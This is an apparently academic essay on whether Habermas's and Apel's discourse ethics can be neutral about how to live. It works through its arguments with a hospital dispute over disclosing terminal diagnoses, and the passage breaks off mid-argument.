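# Can a procedure for settling moral conflicts be neutral about how to live? Discourse ethics and deliberation about values

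## What discourse ethics claims, and what neutrality could mean

Discourse ethics is a theory of what makes moral norms (general rules about how people ought to act) valid. The German philosophers Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) and Karl-Otto Apel (1922–2017) developed it, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. They held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in free discussion. The theory consists of a procedure rather than a list of duties, and the people concerned must use it to find out what they owe one another. Habermas presented this procedure as neutral among conceptions of the good life, or differing views of what makes a life worth living. His critics reply that it works only for people who already live in a certain way, for instance those who let their traditions be questioned and are moved by the needs of others.

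According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, Habermas reserves the word "discourse" for speech in which people give reasons to convince everyone to accept a disputed claim. Discourse begins when an understanding that people normally rely on has broken down. For example, someone objects to a rule that others took for granted, and they stop to argue about it instead of carrying on or forcing a resolution. When the dispute is over what people should do, Habermas calls this practical discourse.

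Suppose a hospital serves two communities. One believes that a doctor must tell a patient directly when an illness is fatal. The other believes that the family should hear first and decide what the patient learns, and when. Doctors cannot follow both rules with the same patient, so they need to know which to follow when the results arrive. They could follow the custom of the patient's own community, but a woman from the second community may want to hear the news herself. Asking every patient in advance seems fair, but it takes the decision away from the family, and the communities disagree about whether the family should have it.

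### From Kant's solitary test to real discussion

Habermas was a teenager when he learned from the Nuremberg trials what the regime he had grown up under had done. In the 1950s he became assistant to the philosopher Theodor Adorno at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, and readers have since counted him as a member of the "Frankfurt School" of critical social theorists, a label that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats with caution. He also argued in newspapers for most of his life. *Jürgen Habermas* (Pensky 2026) traces this public writing from an attack on Martin Heidegger in 1953, when Habermas was 24, to an essay on European unity in November 2025. He died on 14 March 2026 (Verovšek 2026, *Habermas's Gaza Misjudgment Does Not Doom His Legacy*).

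Habermas's first major book, *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962), was a history of public argument in the coffee houses, salons and journals of early modern Europe. In principle anyone who could read could join in, but nearly all the participants were educated men with property. Habermas thought the principle of open participation was worth keeping despite this, and much of the later quarrel over discourse ethics is about whether the principle can be separated from the kind of people who first practised it.

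Apel, Habermas's colleague and lifelong friend, supplied the idea of an "ideal communication community", in which people settle claims by argument alone. Apel was more confident than Habermas about how firmly philosophy could ground such an ethics.

Both men started from Immanuel Kant (1724–1804). Under Kant's test for right action, the categorical imperative, you may act on a maxim (a personal rule of action) only if you could at the same time will that it become a law for everyone. A person can apply this test alone.

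The hospital example shows what can go wrong. A doctor from the first community asks whether she could will that all doctors tell their patients directly. She imagines herself as the patient, finds that she would want to know, and concludes that she could. Her colleague from the second community applies the same test to the opposite rule. He imagines being ill, finds that he would want his family to bear the news for him, and also concludes that he could. Both apply the test honestly, but their upbringing shapes what they imagine wanting as patients.

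In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas (1998) argues that Kant was wrong to assume that each of us can imagine our way into everyone else's situation. That assumption is safe only where people's interests and living conditions are much alike. Where they differ, Habermas argues, each person must examine the norm from their own understanding of themselves and the world, which requires communication with the others. Habermas adopted Thomas McCarthy's formula, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the question shifts from what each can will without contradiction as a general law to what all can will in agreement as a universal norm.

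Other philosophers had tried to repair the solitary test. John Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. George Herbert Mead asked anyone who judges a plan to take the position of each person it would affect, an exercise he called ideal role-taking. Habermas (1988), in *Morality and Ethical Life*, replaces both devices with discussion. He argues that Rawls's thought experiment is unnecessary because people who argue seriously already treat one another as free and equal, and that Mead's private exercise becomes a public one that all participants carry out together. He held this view to the end. In a 2019 lecture, published in English as *Once again* (Habermas 2021), he still wanted to move practical reason out of the individual's "inner forum" and into public processes.

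Real discussion, however, never includes everyone. Future patients cannot attend the hospital's meeting, and some present ones are too ill. Habermas therefore allows participants to speak for the absent by imagining their point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this concession has no natural limit. Two people could talk to each other and imagine everyone else's view, and they would then hardly differ from Kant's solitary judge. This seems a sound objection to drawing any sharp line between the two methods, but it doesn't undermine the case of the two doctors, who would each learn something by talking that they had not imagined. The advantage over Kant's method seems to be a matter of degree, and it depends heavily on who takes part.

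### The two principles and the rules of discussion

Habermas sums up the theory in two principles, which he reworded several times. Only the later wordings, from 1998, matter here.

The discourse principle, or (D), is the more general. Under (D), a norm can claim validity only if it "could meet with the acceptance of all concerned in practical discourse". By acceptance, Habermas means agreement for reasons that persuade everyone. If the two communities each made concessions because they expected something in return, they would have a contract, which he explicitly excludes. A group's actual agreement on a norm is also not enough to make it valid under (D). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* interprets consensus as a test of validity, and (D) as working mainly by exposing norms that fail.

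(D) doesn't explain how to argue about a moral norm, so Habermas adds the universalization principle, or (U). It tests a norm by the foreseeable consequences and side effects that everyone's following it would have for "the interests and value-orientations of each individual". The norm is valid when all concerned could accept those effects jointly and without coercion. Habermas at first hoped to deduce (U) from what anyone who argues must take for granted, but very few of his readers think the deduction works.

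Several phrases in (U) carry weight:

- *Foreseeable.* Nobody has to know everything. Participants consider the typical situations they can anticipate, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a separate kind of discussion then deals with how to apply the norm to an unusual case. The hospital may need a rule for adults with cancer before it has thought about a patient with dementia.
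- *Interests and value-orientations.* Early versions of (U) mentioned only interests. Habermas added values so that discussion would not push aside the self-understanding and worldview of particular people or groups. The second community can therefore bring in its view of what a family is for, and need not translate everything into a claim about comfort or health.
- *Jointly.* Participants have to consider the norm from one another's perspectives and, if need be, revise how they describe themselves. Exactly what joint acceptance involves is unclear. Christopher McMahon, whose criticism the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, distinguishes a set of separate judgements that happen to agree from a single judgement that the group makes together. He thinks that Habermas means the group judgement, and that it is incoherent: if each person must wait for all the others before judging, nobody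 has a reason to judge at all.

Then there are the rules of the discussion itself. Habermas took them from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy and offered them as a sample, never as a complete list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them in a form that comes to this:

1. Anyone who is able to speak and act may take part.
2. Everyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express his or her attitudes, desires and needs.
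3. No one may use coercion, whether from outside the discussion or within it, to keep a speaker from exercising these rights.

By 1998 Habermas preferred to list four presuppositions of argumentation, which anyone who argues seriously must take for granted: nobody who could make a relevant contribution is left out, all have an equal chance to contribute, they mean what they say, and they say yes or no only because of the better reasons. He knew that actual meetings fall short of this, but participants who discover a serious breach have grounds to doubt the result. If the hospital's committee learned that a young woman had kept quiet because her uncle was sitting beside her, it could no longer treat her silence as consent.

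The first two of Alexy's rules grant permissions, and the third forbids anyone to obstruct their use. None of them requires a participant to question anything. But when one person is permitted to do something, others have to tolerate it. If the young woman may question any assertion, then her uncle, whose word the family has always treated as final, must listen to her questions and is expected to answer them. Someone from a family where such questions are ordinary would hardly notice the rule.

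### Moral questions and ethical questions

In everyday English "moral" and "ethical" mean nearly the same. Habermas separates them. A moral question is a question about what is equally good for all. An ethical question is a question about what is a good life for me or for us. (On this usage "discourse ethics" is a misnomer, since the theory is about morality. Habermas later conceded that he should have called it the discourse theory of morality.)

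Ethical questions can be personal or collective. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of someone who asks whether a profession suits her character and goals, and a political community that asks whether a policy fits its identity. The answers hold for the person or community that gives them. They are also a matter of degree, since one can value something more or less. A moral norm, by contrast, binds everyone and is either valid or not. For Habermas, moral norms take priority, so people may pursue their idea of a good life only within the limits that valid norms set.

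The same topic can raise an ethical or a moral question, depending on how people approach it. Members of the second community might ask one another the ethical question of how they want to look after their dying, and whether the old custom still expresses who they are. When they discuss with the first community which rule of disclosure is equally good for everyone the hospital treats, they are asking a moral question. Habermas also recognizes pragmatic questions about the best means to an end already chosen, such as how a doctor should phrase the news so that the patient understands it.

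The claim to neutrality depends on this division. People with different ideas of the good life cannot expect to agree on ethical questions, so Habermas asks them to agree only on moral ones. Many philosophers doubt that he can draw the line as sharply as he needs to. For example, Dana argues in *A Critical Analysis of Jurgen Habermas's Discourse Theory of Morality* that it rests on assumptions Habermas did not admit, among them that the participants are equals.

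### Three things "neutral" could mean

Someone who calls the hospital's procedure neutral might be making any of three claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

A procedure has *neutrality of justification* if the argument for it does not use any conception of the good as a premise. Suppose the hospital defended open discussion by arguing that it is better to live with full knowledge of one's condition than to be sheltered from it. The hospital would then have decided in favor of the first community before the discussion began.

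Habermas claims this kind of neutrality. He wrote in 1998 that morality gets its meaning from the structure of communication, independently of the various conceptions of the good. Apel made a similar claim for his own version. In an essay in Benhabib and Dallmayr's *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (1990), he set out to ground the basic form of the ethics without relying on any picture of a possible better world, though he granted that it anticipates something not yet real. Neither man thought the claim was easy to defend. Habermas had said in 1988 that moral theorists must prove that their principle does not merely reflect the prejudices of "the adult, white, well-educated, western male of today", and he called this the hardest part of the work. Ten years later he thought it would be hard to dispute the neutrality of (D), since people argue in every culture and have no substitute for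 argument. He was less sure about (U), because he might have formulated it in a way that assumed a conception of the good that other cultures do not share. He offered the argument from the presuppositions of argumentation to dispel that suspicion.

A procedure has *neutrality of demands* if nobody needs a particular character or way of life to take part. Habermas claims only a thin form of this neutrality. He holds that anyone who can speak and act may join, and that every society has some practice of giving reasons. But he conceded in 1988 that people often lack the upbringing that would let them learn the dispositions and abilities moral argument requires, and that a universal morality depends on a form of life that "meets it halfway".

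The thin form seems enough for him only as long as everyone regards the required traits as harmless. Following a proof in geometry takes training and patience, and nobody concludes that the theorem favours patient people. But suppose the uncle at the hospital meeting considers a readiness to question one's elders a defect of character. Someone who tells him to acquire it must give him a reason. If the reason is that people who question their elders live better lives, the justification relies on a conception of the good and is no longer neutral. So although the two senses of neutrality are defined separately, a procedure that demands enough of its participants can lose neutrality of justification too.

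A procedure has *neutrality of effect* if no way of life fares worse because of it. Habermas does not claim this, and he does not need to, because any norm makes some ways of living harder. A valid norm against cruelty is bad for those who live by cruelty, and hardly anyone would call that a fault in the norm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as describing (U) as a rule that "eliminates as non-generalizable content" the concrete values of particular lives and communities. Whichever rule the hospital adopts, one community will find its custom harder to keep up, but that alone does not show that the procedure was biased.

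Effects still count, because under (U) the participants must weigh how a norm would affect each person's interests and values. The norm fails if those who stand to lose could not freely accept the loss. So a community that repeatedly loses out can legitimately ask whether its members could have accepted this or whether they merely stopped objecting.

### Hegel's question

The doubt about neutrality of justification goes back to G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831), who criticized Kant for detaching morality from the lives people actually lead. Hegel started from *Sittlichkeit*, usually translated as "ethical life", which means the customs, institutions and relationships in which people find themselves before they begin to reflect. According to Habermas, the difficult theoretical question behind Hegel's criticisms is whether one can define justice, rightness or the moral point of view "independently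 of any vision of the good life".

Habermas had a strong reason for wanting a procedure to be neutral about how to live. He put it most plainly in the 2019 lecture, where he asked why citizens outraged by an injustice should adapt their standards to a notion of the good that their society supposedly already embodies. The woman from the second community who wants to hear her own diagnosis is in this position. If her community's idea of a good life fixes what justice means, she can complain that her family has misapplied the custom, but not that the custom itself wrongs her. This is a good argument for wanting an independent standard, but it doesn't show that one exists.

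Habermas admitted in "Morality and Ethical Life" that context-free definitions of a moral principle "have not been satisfactory up to now". He nevertheless believed that discourse ethics could solve the problem and that negative definitions were a step in the right direction. A negative definition identifies what morality should protect people from, referring to the damaged life instead of describing the good life. In his account, people are open to such damage because they become individuals only through relations with others. Each person's identity therefore stays fragile and depends on recognition that others can withhold. Morality has to protect both the individual, through equal respect, and the web of relations that supports the individual, through solidarity.

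Agreeing on what damages a life may be no easier than agreeing on what makes one good. The first community thinks a dying man has been deceived if his relatives all know the news and he does not, while the second thinks a man who hears it alone from a stranger has been abandoned. Habermas's account lends support to both complaints, since the first is about respect and the second about solidarity. He acknowledges that his concept of justice includes those "structural aspects of the good life" that can be distinguished from any specific form of life as a whole. His claim to neutrality of justification therefore depends on whether every form of life really has these aspects, including those whose members would describe them differently or reject them. Habermas thought he could find them in arguing, which all people do whatever else divides them.

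## Justifying the rules of discussion

Habermas and Apel both hoped to justify discourse ethics without relying on a view of the good life. They started instead from argument, which they took to be something people do in every culture. They needed to show that nobody can argue without accepting certain rules, and then that these rules lead to a moral principle. Most of the dispute has been about the second task, but the method they used for the first already shows how much they could hope to justify.

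### Performative contradiction

A statement can conflict with the act of making it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from G. E. Moore: "It is raining but I don't believe it." Both halves could be true, since it can rain without the speaker believing it. But a speaker who asserts that it is raining presents himself as believing it, and here he then denies that he does. Habermas and Apel call such a conflict a performative contradiction. Kettner, in *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas*, defines it as an inconsistency between the content of a claim and something the speaker must presuppose for it to count as a claim.

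Suppose the chair of the hospital's committee reports, "We kept the younger women out of the room, and so we convinced ourselves that the rule was right for everyone." By saying "convinced", he claims that reasons settled the question, but he also admits that the committee shut out people who may have had reasons on the other side. He could have said without contradiction that the committee kept the women out and got its way. Habermas used sentences like the chair's to find the rules of discussion. If someone has to rely on a rule in order to argue against it, then everyone who argues presupposes that rule.

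The rules that pass this test may require less than they seem to. Habermas's first presupposition is that the discussion excludes nobody who could make a *relevant* contribution. If the uncle at the hospital meeting thinks that young people have nothing relevant to say about dying, he can keep his niece out and still claim to have been convinced by reasons. He may well be wrong about what she knows, but he has not contradicted himself.

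Apel and Habermas disagreed about what the test proves. Apel believed it could give ethics an "ultimate justification" (*Letztbegründung*). In Kettner's account, a claim has this status if anyone who argues against it falls into a performative contradiction, and anyone who tries to deduce it from other premises begs the question because he already relies on it when he argues. So nobody can refute such a claim, and nobody needs to prove it. In a 1973 paper, Apel tried to show that the norms of a minimal ethics follow directly from presuppositions of this kind.

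Habermas thought the test could identify the rules of discussion but could not justify them. According to Christoph Lumer, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia cites, Habermas had tried Apel's stronger argument in a manuscript but dropped it before publication. He came to treat his list of presuppositions as a hypothesis about a human practice, which evidence could overturn. He called the presuppositions universal only in the sense that nobody has found an alternative to them. Apel replied by asking what it could mean to falsify the presuppositions of argument, since anyone who tried would be arguing and so would already rely on them.

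Moore's sentence seems to favour Habermas, because it may be true even though nobody can sensibly assert it. Similarly, a rule that nobody can coherently argue against may still be only a rule that arguers cannot avoid. Apel could reasonably answer that philosophers need not worry about a doubt for which nobody can argue. But his result would then apply only to people while they are arguing, which falls short of the ethics he wanted.

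Apel's basic norm was that the community of those who communicate must take up every human need that argument can reconcile with the needs of others. Kettner points out that Apel reached this norm by also assuming that one should not sacrifice an individual human interest unnecessarily. Most people would agree with this assumption, but an ascetic who thinks it good in itself to give up one's interests could reject it and argue for his view without contradicting himself. Apel's justification therefore seems to depend on a moral premise that is not part of every way of life, even though he presented all of it as something no one who argues can deny.

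### The argument for (U)

Habermas wanted to derive less, only a rule for testing norms. He changed the order of the argument over the years. In 1983 he derived (U) from the rules of discussion together with a "weak idea of normative justification", and then inferred (D) from (U). Later he started from (D) and argued towards (U). Habermas's 1998 version comes to this:

1. People who argue about a norm make the four presuppositions of argumentation: openness, an equal chance to speak, sincerity and freedom from coercion.
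2. To justify a norm is to give reasons that could win the acceptance of everyone concerned. This is the weak idea of justification, which (D) expresses.
3. Because the discussion is open and all have equal rights in it, only reasons that give equal weight to everyone's interests and values can influence the outcome.
4. Because nobody deceives or coerces anyone, nothing except reasons can tip the balance.
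5. Because the participants credit one another with the aim of reaching agreement, they can accept the norm only jointly.
6. A norm is therefore valid when all could jointly and freely accept its effects on each person, which is (U).

One can see why this appealed to him. If the hospital's managers propose to tell relatives first because it saves the doctors time, patients in the room will ask why that should matter to them. The managers cannot silence or lie to them, so they have to find a reason that patients could also accept. Reasons that serve only one side tend to drop out without anyone having to appeal to a moral principle.

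### Where the argument breaks

The Stanford Encyclopedia names only William Rehg as a reader who may think that the derivation works. Step 3 is the most obvious gap, because giving everyone an equal chance to speak does not entail giving everyone's interests equal weight. When engineers meet to decide whether a bridge will hold, all of them may speak and only good reasons should count, but their interests have no bearing on the answer. So the rules of arguing cannot make interests relevant by themselves, and something about norms must do it.

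Whether the argument works now depends on what "justifying a norm" means in step 2. If it only means giving reasons that could convince everyone, the uncle can say that God laid down the custom of telling the family first. Everyone is free to question this claim, and if it convinces them, they will accept the norm for a reason unrelated to its effects on anybody's interests. To exclude the uncle's reason, Habermas has to mean that people justify a norm by showing that its effects are acceptable to each person. But then step 2 already contains most of (U), and the four presuppositions add little.

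Logi Gunnarsson states this difficulty in general terms. He calls Habermas's argument "rationalist" because it starts from minimal premises about rationality that even a moral sceptic would have to accept and arrives at a substantial account of the moral point of view. He examined Habermas's arguments of this type and concluded that all of them fail. The political theorist Seyla Benhabib had already argued in 1986 that (U) is redundant. In her view, (D) is enough, and Habermas should support it with openly stated moral premises.

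Rehg, who translated Habermas's main work on law into English, tried to repair the derivation by saying more about what norms are for. People need norms when their interests conflict and they have to live together anyway, so a reason for or against a norm must relate to how it affects what people want and value. Interests are then part of the subject under discussion, as loads and materials are in a discussion about bridges. This closes part of the gap, but it commits Rehg to a particular view of norms. The uncle could reject that view without making a mistake in logic, by saying that his family's custom exists to honour God and that settling conflicts between relatives is at most a useful by-product.

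Albrecht Wellmer, who had worked with Habermas in Frankfurt, raised a different objection in *Ethik und Dialog* (1986). He granted that people have obligations when they argue, such as not suppressing a relevant argument, but held that these apply only within the discussion. The uncle can follow every rule while debating at the hospital, then go home and decide alone what his sick brother may know. He breaks no rule by doing so, because he is not discussing anything at home and the rules do not oblige him to start a discussion with anybody. Wellmer therefore distinguished obligations of rationality, which concern arguments regardless of who offers them, from moral obligations, which concern people regardless of how well they argue.

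This difference matters for the niece. Suppose one of the doctors knows all her arguments and presents them better than she could. The committee then loses no arguments by leaving her out, yet many people would think that it has wronged her. Habermas would agree, because he holds that agreement depends on a "nonsubstitutable" yes or no from each individual. In a dispute about facts, however, no particular person's yes is indispensable in this way once the evidence has been gathered. The demand that the niece agree in person seems to come from a view of what others owe her, and that view is hard to find in the mere practice of arguing.

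By 1998 Habermas had accepted the first half of Wellmer's objection. He wrote that the rules of arguing have no immediate practical effects outside discourse, and that no moral obligation can follow from them alone. The obligation attaches to the norms that people bring into the discussion and find acceptable there. Wellmer's point is therefore more damaging to Apel, who described what arguers presuppose as a shared moral responsibility, than to Habermas, who claimed only that the content of these presuppositions was relevant to morality.

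### The charge of circularity

Openness, equality, honesty and freedom from force resemble liberal virtues, so critics suspected that Habermas could derive a morality of equal respect from the presuppositions of argument because he had already built one into them. He replied that the presuppositions are rules of arguing and have no moral content. Openness lets anyone enter the discussion but does not yet imply that any norm binds everyone. People have the duty to be truthful and the right to an equal chance to speak as participants in an argument. The ban on coercion covers the exchange of arguments and leaves open how participants treat one another elsewhere.

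Habermas has not assumed his conclusion in step 1, and a comparison with chess helps explain why. Chess players have equal rights to move, and a player who moves twice in a row is no longer playing chess. We can explain this rule without believing that the players are moral equals. Habermas can likewise explain why people in a discussion need an equal chance to speak without assuming moral equality, since a group that silences some of its members may miss a good argument.

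Habermas's reply makes (U) harder to derive, because the less moral content the rules of arguing have, the less morality anyone can derive from them. He answers that the content of the presuppositions reaches morality through a rule of argument, which then selects norms of action. But this rule is (U) itself, and step 3 relies on the idea of justification in step 2, so the charge of circularity returns there. His reply succeeds for the first premise, but it fails, or at least remains unproven, for the second.

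How much the circularity matters depends on the argument's purpose. In 1983 Habermas was trying to answer a sceptic who doubts that there are any valid moral norms, and such a sceptic will not accept a moral premise. Someone who wants a procedure that does not favour one way of life over another could accept one, because a premise can be moral without describing a good life, and people who live very differently might all agree to it. So even a circular argument for (U) could have neutrality of justification, but its defenders would have to show that people can hold its moral premise whatever they think about how to live.

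### (U) as a hypothesis

Habermas gradually stopped claiming that he could deduce (U). In 1998 he introduced it as a proposal reached by abduction, which is inference to the best explanation. A doctor who sees a fever and a certain rash infers measles because measles would explain both. (U) would likewise explain how people who argue about norms tell valid ones from invalid ones. James Gordon Finlayson, who criticized the deduction, considers this the best way to understand (U).

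If (U) is a hypothesis, it needs data to support it. Habermas expected participants to be satisfied with (U) as long as it proved useful and had no counterintuitive results, and he expected it to select norms such as those that express human rights. This is good evidence for people who already believe in human rights, but the two communities at the hospital find different results counterintuitive. The first would be suspicious of a test that let relatives keep a diagnosis from a competent adult, while the second would be suspicious of one that made a stranger tell the patient while his family waited outside. Even if (U) is the best explanation of the first community's judgements, the second community still needs a reason to accept those judgements as better data than its own.

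Habermas said that the case for (U) also needed premises from modernization theory, which describes how societies change as religion and tradition lose their common authority. He described a community whose members still argue about right and wrong but no longer share a way of life. They do not want to fight or merely strike a bargain, so they first try to agree on a new common idea of the good life, but they fail because they now live too differently. All they still have in common is that they are deliberating, so they look to the form of deliberation for what their shared beliefs used to provide, and arrive first at (D) and then at (U). Habermas stressed that, unlike the choice Rawls imagined, this could have happened under real conditions.

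The hospital's situation resembles this scenario in that neither community can expect the other to adopt its customs, and both have to use the same wards. But the scenario starts after the common way of life has gone, while members of the second community may feel that theirs is intact and simply has new neighbours. In the scenario, the participants have also already decided to settle the conflict by argument. And Habermas conceded that what all communicating people have in common is not enough to show that a particular community *ought* to exchange its own values for an egalitarian universalism. He could close this gap by calling the change to modern morality a learning process, as he did elsewhere, but that claim has led to the charge of Eurocentrism.

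The argument that remains is conditional. If people live in a plural society and still want to settle moral conflicts by giving reasons, they have nothing better to rely on than (U). Many readers of Habermas meet this condition, so the argument may be good enough for them. But it falls far short of the original plan, which was to show how morality follows from the conditions of successful communication. Kettner has said that this project effectively disappeared.

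### Starting from respect

Benhabib thought it better to admit the moral premises at the beginning, and she proposed two. Universal respect means that everyone capable of speech and action has a right to take part in the moral conversation. Egalitarian reciprocity means that all participants have the same rights, for instance to raise a new topic or to ask others to justify what they take for granted. These premises are close to Alexy's rules, but Benhabib offered them as part of a modern moral outlook that its holders can defend with reasons, knowing that it has a history. She did not claim that people accept them merely by arguing.

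This approach does not depend on the failed derivation of equality from the practice of argument. It does, however, assume that the niece has a moral right to question her uncle, so if he believes that the young should not question the old, the procedure contradicts him from the start. A defender of the procedure can reply that the uncle is wrong, but would then be arguing against part of his way of life and could no longer claim to be neutral about it.

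Larmore (1999), in *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism*, tried to start from a smaller premise. He criticized (D) as Habermas stated it in his work on law and democracy, where Habermas called it neutral between law and morality. Larmore asked why anyone should believe that norms must be acceptable to everyone they bind. Habermas's answer was roughly that religion and metaphysics have lost their authority, so people have only their own agreement to go by. Larmore thought this does not follow. Someone who sees that religious authority has collapsed might conclude that political life has no good basis at all, or might decide to maximize the general welfare. To conclude that agreement is needed, one must already think that people deserve to have rules justified to them.

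His own explanation starts from the fact that political rules, unlike other moral rules, are backed by state force. People can think and act for reasons. If we secure their obedience by threats alone, we use this ability only to make them fear us, and treat them merely as means. Respect for persons therefore requires that a rule backed by force be as justifiable to them as it presumably is to us. This principle cannot get its authority from an agreement among citizens, because it is the reason they look for agreement.

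Habermas had replied to an earlier version of this criticism that citizens first grant one another rights when they form a political community, and that rights against the state come later. Larmore pointed to Habermas's description of the first step, in which citizens recognize "one another as equals". They bring that recognition with them rather than acquiring it by forming the community, and it determines what kind of community they form. Larmore seems to me right about this supposed foundation only if there are other ways of founding a state by popular will. He gives the example of modern dictatorships, which also claim to draw their authority from the people.

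Larmore's premise commits the uncle to less than Benhabib's does. It applies only to rules backed by force, so he need not let his niece question him at dinner. Larmore rejects (D) as a general principle because he thinks some moral norms bind people who would never accept them. He also argues that respect for persons fits many ideas of the good life, including those that value belonging above critical reflection. The uncle may regard his duties to his family as part of who he is, not as something he chose, and still hold that nobody should force a rule on others without a reason they could accept. Even so, Larmore does not call the principle universal. Some people have sincerely rejected it, and a person can reason well and in good faith without holding it. He thinks liberals overlook this because the principle is so familiar to them.

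### Rawls's narrower claim

Rawls also tried to keep his premises modest by limiting his subject to political life. He wanted a conception of justice that citizens could defend without relying on a "comprehensive doctrine", his term for a religious, philosophical or moral view that reaches well beyond politics. Citizens with different doctrines could then support the same conception for their own reasons, which he called an overlapping consensus.

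In 1995 Rawls and Habermas debated their theories in the *Journal of Philosophy*. Habermas wrote first and Rawls replied. Kędziora recounts that Habermas then responded in a chapter published in 1996. Rawls's main charge was that Habermas's theory is a comprehensive doctrine, while his own is only political. Larmore agrees, and quotes Rawls's comparison of Habermas with Hegel, according to which Habermas offers "a philosophical analysis of the presuppositions of rational discourse" which he presents as including whatever was substantial in religion and metaphysics.

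The uncle's appeal to God shows what Rawls had in mind. Under (U), participants must consider how a norm would affect the uncle's values, including his faith. But he was making a claim about what God commands, not reporting what matters to him, and he may not recognize that claim when it is restated as one of his values. Habermas gave Rawls some support here when he wrote that modern societies judge worldviews "more by the authenticity of the life styles they shape" than by whether their statements are true. Larmore takes him to mean that nobody can rationally believe such statements any longer, which is one side of a dispute between believers and unbelievers. Habermas was more careful in his later work, where he defended a philosophy that the Stanford Encyclopedia describes as agnostic about God and open to the truth in religious language.

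Habermas's defenders have questioned whether Rawls's charge matters. Andrew Lister distinguishes controversial philosophy from controversial religion or morality. He argues that citizens of other faiths cannot regard a constitution as legitimate if it rests on one religion, but that a disputed theory of meaning behind a political theory causes no such practical problem. Anthony Laden adds that Rawls holds a theory to the standards of justification that apply to a political system. They have a point, since the hospital's committee can follow the rules of discussion without knowing Habermas's theory. The defence is weaker when a participant asks why he should accept the result. Someone then has to give him the argument for the procedure, and if that argument includes the claim that religious authority can no longer settle anything, he has good reason to call it partisan.

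Habermas's own answer was largely that Rawls needed an independent moral standpoint as much as he did. Rawls counts only "reasonable" doctrines towards the overlapping consensus, so he needs a standard for what is reasonable, and the doctrines cannot supply the standard used to judge them. It is also not enough that the doctrines happen to overlap. Each citizen would then check the conception of justice against his own doctrine and observe that others had done the same, without ever judging it together with them from a shared point of view. Habermas thought his own theory was the more modest one, because it explained only the moral point of view and the procedure of democratic legitimation, and left the rest to citizens.

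This answer shows that Rawls has moral premises too, but not that Habermas's theory is free of comprehensive claims. Sympathetic readers of Rawls agree that he has moral premises. Forst (2017), in an article also called *Political Liberalism*, reads Rawls's theory as moral and Kantian but not comprehensive, and finds the Kantian element mainly in the word "reasonable". But in a 1998 letter, reprinted in the expanded edition of his book, Rawls called it "a serious mistake" to think his view was Kant's or similar to it, and planned to delete the phrases that had given readers this idea.

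In the essay on public reason in *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) argues that the duty to give reasons other citizens could accept applies only to fundamental political questions, such as constitutional rights and basic justice. It applies to judges, officials and candidates for office, and citizens fulfil the duty by holding these people to it. Churches, universities and other associations may argue however they like. Most of the hospital's dispute would fall outside these limits. If a supreme court had to decide whether patients have a constitutional right to their diagnosis, the judges would need public reasons, but Rawls offers little guidance to a committee drafting rules for its own wards. He avoids taking sides on many questions about how to live by not trying to settle them.

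Even within politics, Rawls did not claim to be neutral towards everyone. He counted a doctrine as reasonable only if it accepted constitutional democracy and its idea of legitimate law. He thought that most major religions could do so, apart from their fundamentalist forms. He wrote that political liberalism "does not engage" people who see politics as a struggle to win the world for the whole truth. Apel believed he could reach even these people, because they would contradict themselves as soon as they argued for their position. But they can avoid the contradiction by declining to argue.

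## Agreeing to settle a conflict by argument

A person can refuse to argue without being a zealot. Suppose a man is dying in the hospital, and his two sons, who belong to the second community, know it. Their custom is to bear the news themselves so that he doesn't have to, and they never speak of it in front of him. When the committee invites them to a meeting about whether doctors should support this custom, they refuse to come. They think a son who asks strangers whether he should do this for his father has already failed him, whatever the meeting decides.

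This might surprise the committee, since it has asked the sons only to treat their custom for now as a proposal that could be rejected, not to give it up. But nobody can take part in a practical discourse about a norm without first agreeing to treat it this way.

### Treating a norm as a hypothesis

Habermas calls the convictions and habits that a group takes for granted its "lifeworld". DeSouza (1998), in *Models of Moral Philosophy*, explains that people within the lifeworld don't distinguish between a norm that is in force and a norm that is valid. The sons sit with their father and talk about other things, without any theory of disclosure. Once somebody challenges the norm, those who live by it have to separate "we do this" from "this is right" and defend the second claim with reasons, which may prove too weak.

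Habermas knew that starting to question familiar rules could be painful. Gaon (1998), in *Pluralizing Universal "Man"*, quotes a thought experiment in which Habermas compresses adolescence into a single moment. A young person takes a "hypothetical attitude" for the first time towards the rules he grew up with, and they abruptly lose their almost natural authority over him.

Participants can meet this demand without doubting the norm. A mathematician who is certain of a theorem can check an alleged counterexample without becoming any less certain. Habermas also asks participants to step back from their custom only temporarily, and they may return to it if it survives scrutiny. But they may not come to the meeting resolved to say no whatever they hear, since that would break the presupposition that only the better reasons decide the outcome.

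But some commitments, unlike theorems, can be harmed by being examined. A wife could reasonably mind that her husband deliberated about whether to stay faithful, even if he concluded that he should. The sons see their custom the same way. They need a reason to accept the demand that does not already assume they are willing to question the custom.

### The scenario and its two refusals

Habermas gives his fullest answer in a scenario near the end of "A Genealogical Analysis of the Cognitive Content of Morality", the essay to which *Communicative Ethics* belongs. As in the argument for (U), people who have lost their common way of life fall back on the practice of deliberation. Whether the sons have reason to follow them depends on what Habermas assumes.

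His participants still regard their conflicts as moral, and therefore as conflicts that reasons can resolve. This is a substantial assumption. People whose shared beliefs have collapsed might instead decide that such conflicts have no right answer. Or they might think that the answer is still in scripture and that their neighbours no longer look for it there.

Habermas then assumes that nobody involved wants to settle these conflicts by violence "or even compromise". Refusing violence needs little defence, since almost every way of life offers some reason to avoid it, if only fear. Refusing compromise is much more demanding, because in a compromise neither side has to admit that it was wrong. The hospital could let each ward follow the custom of most of its patients. The sons might lose some control over what doctors say, but nobody would examine what they owe their father. For them a bargain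 is less intrusive than an argument, but Habermas's participants have ruled it out at the start.

The participants next try to work out a new common understanding of how to live. They do so "on a secular basis", a condition for which Habermas gives no separate argument. As they examine their deepest values critically, they find that they arrive at competing conceptions of the good. By the time this attempt fails, they have therefore already taken a questioning attitude towards the values they live by, which the sons have not done.

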